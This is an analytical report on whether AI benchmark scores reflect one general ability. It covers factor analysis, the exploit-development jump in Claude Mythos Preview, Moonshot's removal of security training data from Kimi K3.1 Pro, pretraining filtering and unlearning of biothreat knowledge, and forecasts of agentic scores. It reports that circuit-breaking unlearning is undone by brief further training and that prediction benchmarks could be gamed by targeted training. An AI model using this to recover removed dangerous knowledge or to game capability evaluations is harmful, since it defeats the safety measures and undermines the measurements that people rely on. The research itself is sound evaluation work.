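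The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set. The 95% interval on the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the adjustment may have made no difference, or it may have removed more than two-fifths of the factor's share.

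The estimates also depend on how Zhu counts models, because results from the same model at several effort settings are not independent. When Zhu kept one configuration for each of the 89 models, the first factor's share was 90.2% before adjustment and fell by 24.1 points after it. Among 58 configurations with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points. These results make a real drop more plausible but leave its size very uncertain.

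Parallel analysis supported only one factor both before and after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, at 0.50 to 1.01. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, loaded at 0.01 on that factor and 0.95 on another. This looks like a rough division between doing and knowing, though a test of broad knowledge also loaded on the factor for economic work, at 0.69. The factors were also correlated, two pairs at about 0.7. Zhu treats the division as a hypothesis to test on future data.

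Zhu then asked whether several factors would predict economic scores better than a single number. The procedure removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. It estimated the factors without using the models whose scores it was about to predict. These are the shares of variation that the best-fitting method for each kind of information explained:

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
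|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| One index (the average of the other benchmarks) | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

The single index of a model's general level predicted the economic scores far better than the model's age and size did. When Zhu used linear methods, three factors predicted slightly better than the single index, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The single index did better than three factors with methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the economic scores less well. Three factors also improved linear predictions of the other eight benchmarks, so the gain isn't evidence that economic work is unusual.

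The test has an important limit for inferring agency from exam scores. When Zhu removed GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still among the eleven predictors, so the 77% partly reflects how well agentic tests predict one another. Zhu acknowledges that removing all four at once would have better tested what the rest can predict.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Few researchers commit to a single explanation. Spearman believed that one general ability explained the pattern in people. Researchers studying AI models more often treat this as a working assumption. Ho and colleagues, for example, fit one capability number while accepting that it simplifies. Kearns gives scale the most weight. Epoch AI slightly favours separate investments as the explanation, though its evidence is weak. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac prefer to call their general factor achievement,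 which is closer to acquired knowledge than to an ability to solve new kinds of problem. Zhu thinks strong correlations are equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve together.

The date-adjusted results are evidence that a shared trend over time isn't the only reason scores move together, but they don't show whether the rest is due to one general ability or to investment in many separate skills. At any given date, a developer with more money and better researchers can be ahead in ten unrelated skills. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may acquire many of the same skills.

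Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that their developers have not trained them for. The scores should follow the models' general level if one ability drives performance, but not if developers have to train each skill separately. If the skills overlap, the result would depend on what the new test had in common with familiar ones, so several unusual tests would be better than one. Outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. A more direct approach is to train or remove one skill and see whether the others change.

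### Comparing models of the same generation

Even without knowing the cause, someone could use the correlations to make predictions. But most people who choose between models are comparing a few recent ones, and correlations are usually weaker in such a narrow group. Statisticians call this restriction of range. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the standard formula for estimating the correlation in a wide group from a narrow one. Turned round, it is

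$$r = \frac{R\,u}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + R^2u^2}}$$

where *R* is the correlation across all models, *r* is the correlation in the narrower group, and *u* is the fraction of the original spread in the first score that remains.

Suppose that hacking and office-work scores have a correlation of *R* = 0.8 across all models, and that the leading models' hacking scores have only 30% of the spread across all models (*u* = 0.3). The correlation among the leading models is then about 0.37.

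Hacking scores predict office-work scores as accurately in points among the leading models as across all models, but they are a poor guide to which leading model will do best, because the leading models differ less from one another. Across all models, the part of the office-work score that hacking scores predict has a standard deviation of 0.8, and individual models vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.6. Among the leading models, the predictable part has a standard deviation of only 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), while the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.6.

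Milder selection lowers correlations less. In an example from *Direct Selection*, a statistics text, dropping every case more than half a standard deviation below average leaves 69% of the spread. That would lower a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.68.

The formula assumes that someone chose the group by its scores on one of the two tests. Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that selection is almost always indirect. People usually pick leading AI models by release date or general reputation, which narrows the range on both tests. Suppose a single factor accounts for 80% of the variance on each test, and the leading models have 30% of the usual standard deviation on this factor. The factor's contribution to the variance falls from 0.8 to 0.072 (0.8 × 0.3²), while the part specific to each test stays at 0.2. The correlation becomes 0.072 / 0.272, or about 0.26, which is even lower than the formula's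 answer.

The ordinary correlation between benchmark scores is enough to estimate how good a model will be compared with all others, including much older ones. But to estimate whether it will be unusually good for its release date, a forecaster needs the correlation between the scores' deviations from their trends over time.

Suppose hacking and office-work scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.8 with release date. The correlation between their deviations from trend over time is then (0.8 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.44. If a model's hacking score is two standard deviations above the trend for its release date, its expected office-work score is only about 0.9 standard deviations above trend. Assuming normal distributions, the office-work score has an 11% chance of being at least two standard deviations above trend. Someone who mistakenly used the ordinary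 correlation of 0.8 would expect the office-work score to be 1.6 standard deviations above trend and put that chance at 25%.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results stood out because they were so far above trend. To judge from them whether the model was also ahead of its time at office work, we would need to know how strongly deviations from trend on different benchmarks correlate. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.71. Kearns found 0.48, but for deviations from what a model's size predicts. Neither study included a dangerous-capability evaluation. Krakauer's adjustment also doesn't remove differences in size, and Kearns's doesn't remove differences in age. Either difference can make a model better or worse than expected at everything, so the correlation may well be lower among leading models of similar size and age.

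## What happens when one skill is raised or removed

An experiment that changes one skill in one model avoids most of the problems with correlations. The versions before and after the change have the same developer and size and are almost the same age, so these can't explain a difference in their scores. If training a model to hack also makes it better at bookkeeping, the two skills share something. If its hacking skill can rise or fall without affecting its bookkeeping, a hacking score is weaker evidence of bookkeeping skill.

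In the one-factor formula, a score depends on a shared ability and on a part specific to the test, and a developer can raise either one. Suppose that new training raises the shared ability by *δ* and the part specific to hacking by *τ*. With loadings *λ*_H for hacking and *λ*_O for office work, the gain in office work for each point gained in hacking is

$$T = \frac{\lambda_O\,\delta}{\lambda_H\,\delta + \tau}$$

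If hacking and office work load equally on the shared ability and a model's hacking score rises by two standard deviations, the expected improvement in office work depends on what caused the rise. If the whole rise came from the shared ability, *T* is 1 and office work should also improve by two standard deviations. If half of it came from hacking practice, office work should improve by only one. If all of it came from hacking practice, *T* is 0 and office work should not improve, even if the two scores were closely correlated in the past. Those correlations depend on how developers trained earlier models, and developers can change their methods.

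### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, was far better than its predecessors at exploit development. This means turning a known flaw in a program into an attack that works. Here is how it compared with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
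| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: most severe kind of attack, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two results, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the other two. Anthropic ran all these tests itself, but the designers of ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts.

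Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for hacking, to compare the jump with the usual pace of progress. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). An early version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some people saw no jump.

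Most of the fifteen benchmarks test exploit development, and the evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI knew of no public test of flaw-finding that was still hard enough for the best models, so it looked at real discoveries. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and raised four false alarms. One hacking skill may therefore have jumped while a closely related one improved much less.

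### How the Cyber ECI works

Epoch AI builds the index in three steps. It first fits general and cyber benchmarks together, which gives each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b. It then keeps those values fixed and looks for the capability *C*ₘ that best fits model *m*'s cyber scores *y* alone. Apart from a small term that keeps the estimates from becoming extreme, this means finding

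$$\min_{C_m} \sum_{b \in \text{cyber}} \Big(\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big) - y_{mb}\Big)^2$$

The last step stretches or shrinks the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, as they do on the general index:

$$C'_m = 130 + 20\cdot\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet 3.5}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet 3.5}}}$$

Because of this step, the index can't show whether hacking has improved faster than other skills over the long run. Epoch AI has similar indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Even if hacking had improved three times as much as mathematics between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the hacking and mathematics indexes would both show a gain of 20 points.

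A sudden jump is still visible, because a model's lead over the trend, in months, is

$$\text{lead} = 12 \times \frac{\text{points above the trend line}}{\text{points the trend gains per year}}$$

Stretching the scale multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, so it doesn't change Mythos Preview's 7-month lead. The model arrived 7 months before the trend would have reached its level of hacking. A model with a 7-month lead in mathematics would be just as early, but its gain in skill could be larger or smaller.

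### Two explanations for the jump

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills, and call them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page about the programme that gave organisations access to the model, adds that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find its weaknesses. If this is right, *τ* was small and the jump in hacking skill was a sign of wider progress, including in autonomy, which a model would need to move a company's accounts.

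Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on hacking tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is conjecture without inside information, but it is plausible because there is almost unlimited software to attack and a computer can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had practice environments for coding and had been testing its models' hacking skills for years. Direct training would also explain why the gains were largest in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. In that case *τ* was large, and the jump is little evidence that the model got better at bookkeeping.

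The size of the jump doesn't show whether a specific skill or a general improvement caused it, because even a modest general improvement can greatly raise the success rate on tasks with many steps. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and general progress raises the chance of getting each one right from 60% to 90%. The chance of getting all ten right then rises from 0.6% to 35%. The ExploitBench results are consistent with this. All the models could trigger the flaws, and models from Opus 4.6 onwards could take some of the next steps, but only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox, the barrier that contains an attack on the browser component.

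Some evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview was above the trend in general capability. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic as putting it 5.8 points above the trend on the company's internal capability index, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. That is a lead of about five months, well within Epoch AI's 3-to-13-month interval for the model's lead in hacking. If the two leads are comparable, the general lead could explain most of the lead in hacking. They may not be comparable, because Anthropic measured the trend across its own models and Epoch AI measured it across the industry.

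If training a model directly on hacking is enough to make it good at hacking, developers with weaker general models should be able to catch up fairly quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs are tuning their open models for cyber tasks. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

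This comparison supports the conjecture less strongly than it seems to. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards detect hacking requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8, so a hacking test of Fable 5 may actually measure Opus 4.8. Epoch AI also suspects that CyberGym has become too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.3 ranked behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which is harder.

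Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But the word "explicitly" in that account doesn't rule out incidental training. A large collection of coding tasks may contain security tasks that nobody included to teach hacking, and a model could learn a good deal from them. The best way to find out how much is to retrain the model without those tasks.

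### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something close to this before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It made the new model by training Kimi K3 much further. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this training included reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because anyone can download the released model, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without the removed data on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model passed if it got the target to run code of the model's choosing within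 three attempts.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The figure for Kimi K3 is from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The version with security data scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and 48 of those points (83%) remained after Moonshot removed the data.

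Allowing three attempts makes removing the security data look less effective than it was, because a model can fail twice and still pass. If every task were equally hard, every attempt independent and all three models had three tries, the success rates on a single attempt would be about 13%, 43% and 54%. The security data would then account for about 28% of the rise instead of 17%, which is still less than half.

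This supports the idea behind Anthropic's account, that general training can produce hacking skill as a by-product. It doesn't show that the same happened with Mythos Preview, and the 81% may not all come from general skill. Moonshot removed data only from the additional training, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept whatever security knowledge Kimi K3 already had. The filter may also have missed some material. Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, yet security tasks were part of the reinforcement learning, so general and targeted training can be hard to tell apart.

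Kimi K3.1 Pro was still a strong coding agent after the security data was removed. It scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But Maier's account gives only an exploit score for the version with security data. Without that version's Terminal-Bench score, a loss of a few points in general coding could easily go unnoticed.

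Hacking scores can be a misleading measure of agency. Between Kimi K3 and its successor, the share of flaws exploited rose by 48 points, but the score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose by only about 5 points, from 55.95% to 61.2%. The two tests have different scales, so hacking skill didn't necessarily improve nine times as much as skill at long coding tasks. But someone who saw only the hacking scores would probably have expected a much larger improvement in long coding tasks.

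Before the extra training, Kimi K3 was a good general model that lagged in hacking. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this gap to an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, the gap makes sense, because Fable's safeguards would have kept most hacking out of those outputs. Copying another model's answers could then pass on its general skills but not a skill it rarely displays, so a low hacking score would be an unreliable measure of the copy's general ability.

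### Filtering data before training

Hacking skill is hard to remove from an AI system, partly because so much of it is ordinary programming. Knowledge of dangerous biology has clearer boundaries, and researchers have removed it by leaving the relevant documents out of the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They listed terms common in papers related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. They repeated some of the remaining documents in the filtered models' training data so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

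The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, almost as many as the unfiltered model, which scored about 50%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

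The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 subjects outside the filtered areas of biology, and on tests of common sense and reading. Training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, to put the knowledge back, undid much less of the filtering than it did of older safeguards.

A low biology score after this kind of filtering doesn't rule out danger in other domains, or even within biology. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. The models had lost the facts but could still read and use them when they were provided, so an agent with a search tool might recover much of what the filter removed. In that case, a test without search would understate what the agent could do in a real project.

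Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made a finer cut. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Instead of dropping whole documents, they dropped individual tokens, so a history article could lose a sentence about surgery and keep the rest. They measured the effect as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computing used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

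For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for dropping whole documents. The model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and it answered consumers' medical questions correctly a tenth as often. Its scores in biology, other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is some reason to expect it to work in larger ones. But all these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody tested them as agents. The general scores that filtering didn't lower were for answering questions and following simple instructions. Removing virology documents probably wouldn't damage a model's ability to plan, since they have little to do with planning, but neither study measured this.

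Developers of specialised biology models also filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

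### Unlearning

Before these filtering studies, researchers who wanted to remove dangerous knowledge mostly tried unlearning, which changes a model after it has learned the material. WMDP was a standard test of these methods. A good method would lower a model's WMDP score and leave its other scores unchanged.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the strongest methods, circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model to keep its internal activity the same on harmless text but push it in an unrelated direction on dangerous text, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject. It lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, and both methods had similarly small effects on general scores.

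The knowledge was still in the model, even though those results made it look separable. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which contained no lessons on biological threats. Rathi and Radford cite a series of studies in which a few steps of training meant to undo the unlearning defeated other methods. A low score after unlearning therefore shows that the model isn't using its knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

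Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it prevented models from using dangerous facts supplied to them. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

Researchers can remove a skill from a model to see whether other skills depend on it, or add one to see whether the benefits spread. Several studies have tested for this spread by training a model with reinforcement learning in a single domain and measuring its performance in others.

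Training a model in one domain can improve its performance in many others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on different domains. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose by about 20 percentage points whichever domain a copy was trained on. Accuracy on science questions also improved after training on other domains, though less readily. Scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed except after training on logic and puzzles.

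A 20-point gain from training in any domain may mean that reinforcement learning helped the model use what it already knew, rather than that it improved one general ability. If training on something else raises mathematics scores about as much as training on mathematics does, neither can have taught the model much mathematics. The model had probably already learned it from text.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this explanation. In a study of six domains, mathematics, coding and science, which are common in the text that models learn from, gained the most from training on other domains. Logic, simulation and work with tables are rarer in that text, and they improved mainly when the model was trained on them directly.

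Training in other domains improved results on easier mathematics and coding tests, but harder ones, such as problems from the AIME mathematics competition, improved considerably less. The leading models' recent progress has been on hard tasks, so a developer that improves such a model's hacking from good to outstanding may see less improvement in its other skills than one that trains a raw model for the first time.

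Training in one domain can also weaken performance in others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often lowered coding scores. Coding training helped or hurt other skills, depending on whether the model had previously learned to follow instructions. Some of the harm was only in formatting. A raw model trained on code picked up code's rigid format and then answered other questions in a form the scoring program couldn't read, so its scores understated its reasoning ability.

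Transfer may also work better in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Practice with mathematics also made a model better at picking programs, but practice with programs improved its mathematics only slightly and less reliably. The researchers suspect the feedback on code was worse, because a program with a bug can pass a limited set of tests. If so, the difference reflects the quality of the practice material as much as the two skills.

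None of these four studies trained a model on hacking or tested one on tasks that take hours. They show that the benefits of training in one domain can carry over to another, but not that a model that learns persistence from hacking will also be persistent when processing invoices.

### How separable each skill is

Knowledge of a subject is the easiest thing to separate from general ability. A developer can remove it with almost no change in general scores, at least in small models, and an agent may be able to look up what it lacks. Interpreting a virology quiz score therefore requires knowing how the model was trained. A low score is a sign of general weakness in an unfiltered model, but if the developer filtered virology out of the training data, it is mostly a sign that the filter worked.

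Exploit development is only partly separable from general coding skill. Kimi K3 shows that a model can be good at coding but poor at writing exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a model can still become good at writing them after security data is removed, if its general coding training continues. A high exploit score is fairly good evidence of programming skill, because an exploit is a program. It is weaker evidence of skill at office work, which none of these experiments tested.

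Nobody in these studies raised or lowered planning and persistence alone. That would be difficult, because a practice task that teaches a model to keep going also teaches it about the subject of the task. One way around this would be to train two copies of a model on the same hacking techniques, one through short exercises and the other through intrusions that take hundreds of steps, and then give both the accounts project. If the second copy did clearly better, the long intrusions would have taught it something about sustained work that it could use outside hacking. Equal results would mean that the longer practice added nothing that carried over to the accounts.

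## Predicting agentic scores from other tests

The third premise is that the ability shared across tests also drives performance on agentic work. A correlation within one set of scores is fairly weak support for this, because a rule that fits the models it came from may fail on the next one. Forecasting is a harder test, in which researchers fit a rule to some models, use it to predict the scores of others left out of the fitting, and measure the errors. Zhu's held-out test did this, but each prediction also used scores from other agentic benchmarks.

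### The two-step method

Forecasters often estimate a model's general capability from something easy to measure, then convert the estimate into an agentic score. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto laid the groundwork for this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by reducing a table of benchmark scores to its principal components. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation and was a useful predictor of results on many kinds of task.

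Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to forecast how well the best AI agents would do by a given date:

$$z = c\,x + d, \qquad y = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

Here *x* is the release date, *z* is general capability, *y* is the benchmark score, and the other letters are constants estimated from past models. Suppose capability starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year, and the second equation is *y* = σ(0.2[*z* − 110]). The forecast score is then 50% after one year and 88% after two. If the best model after one year is 5 points above the trend, the second equation gives 73% instead of 50%.

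Only the second equation is relevant to the third premise, because the first is a trend line for the speed of AI progress. A forecast can therefore fail because progress sped up, even if general capability and agentic skill are closely linked, or succeed because both continued on trend, even if they are only weakly linked.

To choose a measure of general capability, Pimpale and colleagues tried four candidates on 38 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, and used the earlier groups to predict the benchmark scores of the next. One candidate was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The errors below are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large misses:

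| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| First component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 points |
| Training compute | 10.2 points |
| Release date | 14.6 points |

Predictions that used a model's results on other benchmarks had less than half the error of predictions based on release date alone. But the six benchmarks tested things like graduate-level science, competition mathematics and following instructions, so this is good evidence that tests of that kind predict one another in later models. Pimpale and colleagues then used the method to predict agentic scores without a similar check.

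### Forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts covered three agentic benchmarks: Cybench, SWE-bench Verified (real software issues to fix), and RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where a score of 1 is the level of a human expert). Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, and many models lacked some of the benchmark scores, so the forecasts used release date to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating, then used that rating to predict its agentic score.

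One version of the forecasts assumed a simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues had built and run with 17 models. Another drew on the best results that anyone had published. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, along with the median predictions of 421 people who had answered a survey about the coming year:

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best published results | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
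|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The second column of forecasts is the fairer comparison with the outcomes. Those forecasts were 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. On RE-Bench, where only a forecast with little elicitation was possible, the best score a year earlier had been 0.61. The method predicted a rise of about 0.12 and the actual rise was 0.52, though the final score covers only five of the seven problems.

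Pimpale and colleagues also expected agents to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside that interval, but a range of nearly eight years doesn't exclude much. Their 95% interval for a score of 90% on Cybench began in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months earlier and scored 100% when Anthropic tested it on 35 of the 40 tasks.

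The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because most of their data came from models that didn't reason at length before answering. Two of the three forecasts that missed were too conservative. The final scores don't show which equation caused the errors. To find out, someone could put the actual Chatbot Arena ratings of the late-2025 models into the second equation and see whether its predictions improve.

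The survey respondents predicted scores about as well as the method on two benchmarks and far better on RE-Bench, so the method added little to informed guessing. The respondents also underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Epoch AI suggests that some of them failed to extrapolate existing trends, and that many expected developers to avoid publicising high hacking scores.

Scaffolds make prediction even harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. A method based only on the model's general capability has to predict the same score in both cases, so a forecast of agentic performance means little unless it also specifies the scaffold and the computing budget.

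### Agentic scores from short questions

Because those forecasts started from release dates, they couldn't show which of several models from the same period would be the best agent. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) instead predicted each model's agentic scores from its answers to short questions. It used 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with 19 non-agentic benchmarks and four agentic ones. The motive was cost, since running one SWE-bench Verified task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $1.19, while a question from most of the non-agentic benchmarks costs a cent or two at most.

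For each agentic benchmark, PACE selects 100 questions from almost 60,000. It chooses questions on which models' results track their agentic scores, with some preference for those that also capture the main differences between models. A regression then predicts a model's agentic score from its results on the 100 questions. To test this, Song and colleagues held out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the held-out model's score.

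Removing a model before choosing the questions is essential with so few models. Even if every question were irrelevant to agentic work, roughly 1% would by chance have a rank correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with the agentic scores of 13 models. That is about 600 questions, six times as many as PACE needs, and they wouldn't help predict the fourteenth model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
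|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research and tool use) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so an accuracy of 84% means getting about 14 pairs wrong, compared with 45 or 46 for a coin toss. The average errors are harder to interpret. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but the least accurate ranking, probably because the models' scores on it were close together. If 14 models all score between 70% and 80%, guessing 75% for each is off by at most 5 points but doesn't show which is best.

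This is better evidence for the third premise than a correlation across many years of models. The 14 models came out within about a year of one another, so general progress over time can explain less of the result, and they all ran in the same scaffold. Scores on short questions evidently help a good deal in predicting which recent model is the better agent.

Questions from other tests may predict an agentic score without testing the skills an agent uses. SWE-bench Verified involves fixing code described in text, yet 65 of the 100 questions PACE selected to predict its scores involve images, such as visual puzzles. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguish between them. The visual questions may work simply because they are hard enough to show which models are strongest overall. If so, a developer could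 make the prediction inaccurate by training a model on visual puzzles, which would raise its predicted coding score without improving its coding.

The predictions also depend on how the regression is fitted. Song and colleagues repeatedly resampled the agentic tasks to allow for noise in the scores, then fitted the regression to all the resulting averages. Without this step, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified falls from 0.67 to 0.39. The researchers caution that errors may be larger for a model with a new architecture or a new kind of training, and they recommend updating the set of reference models periodically. Three of the four agentic benchmarks are about software, and none involves a task like three weeks of bookkeeping.

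*APTBench* (2025) found ordinary benchmarks less useful for predicting agentic scores. It compared the scores of base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants, with the agentic scores of the finished versions. MMLU and standard coding and arithmetic tests were poor predictors. The leading models scored similarly on these tests but differed considerably as agents.

The two findings are compatible. *APTBench* used whole benchmarks that had become too easy to separate strong models, while PACE picked out the questions that still separated them. Later training is another difference, because it can improve agentic skills in ways that a test of the base model can't predict. *APTBench* also found that a few models did well on every type of agentic benchmark, and suggests that these models may share a general agentic ability. If so, a model's score on one agentic benchmark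 might be the best predictor of its score on another.

### From capability indexes to time horizons

The benchmarks in PACE consist of fairly short tasks. Time horizons come closer to long work, and Ho and colleagues tested how well the single capability number behind the ECI predicts them. They chose about 60% of the models that METR had measured, fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and predicted the remaining 40%. They measured accuracy with

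$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y* is a measured value, *ŷ* is its prediction and *ȳ* is the average. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than that.

The combined capability number had an *R*² of 0.85. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Of the 38 in the study, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, and the other 18 had a median *R*² of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues note that high values are easy to get in such small samples.

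SWE-bench Verified had a negative *R*², although its tasks are among the most similar to METR's, so the test that looks most relevant may not predict best. The result may also reflect the data more than the benchmark, since the scores Epoch AI collects from outside sources often come from different scaffolds.

The fitted line gives the time horizon in minutes for a capability *C*:

$$h = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

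GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on this scale, so its predicted horizon is about 181 minutes, while METR measured 137 minutes. That is a good prediction given that horizons in METR's data range from seconds to hours, but an error of only 0.2 in capability changes the predicted horizon by a factor of two. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were all within about 0.2 of each other, so the formula is much better at distinguishing generations of models than at ranking the best current ones.

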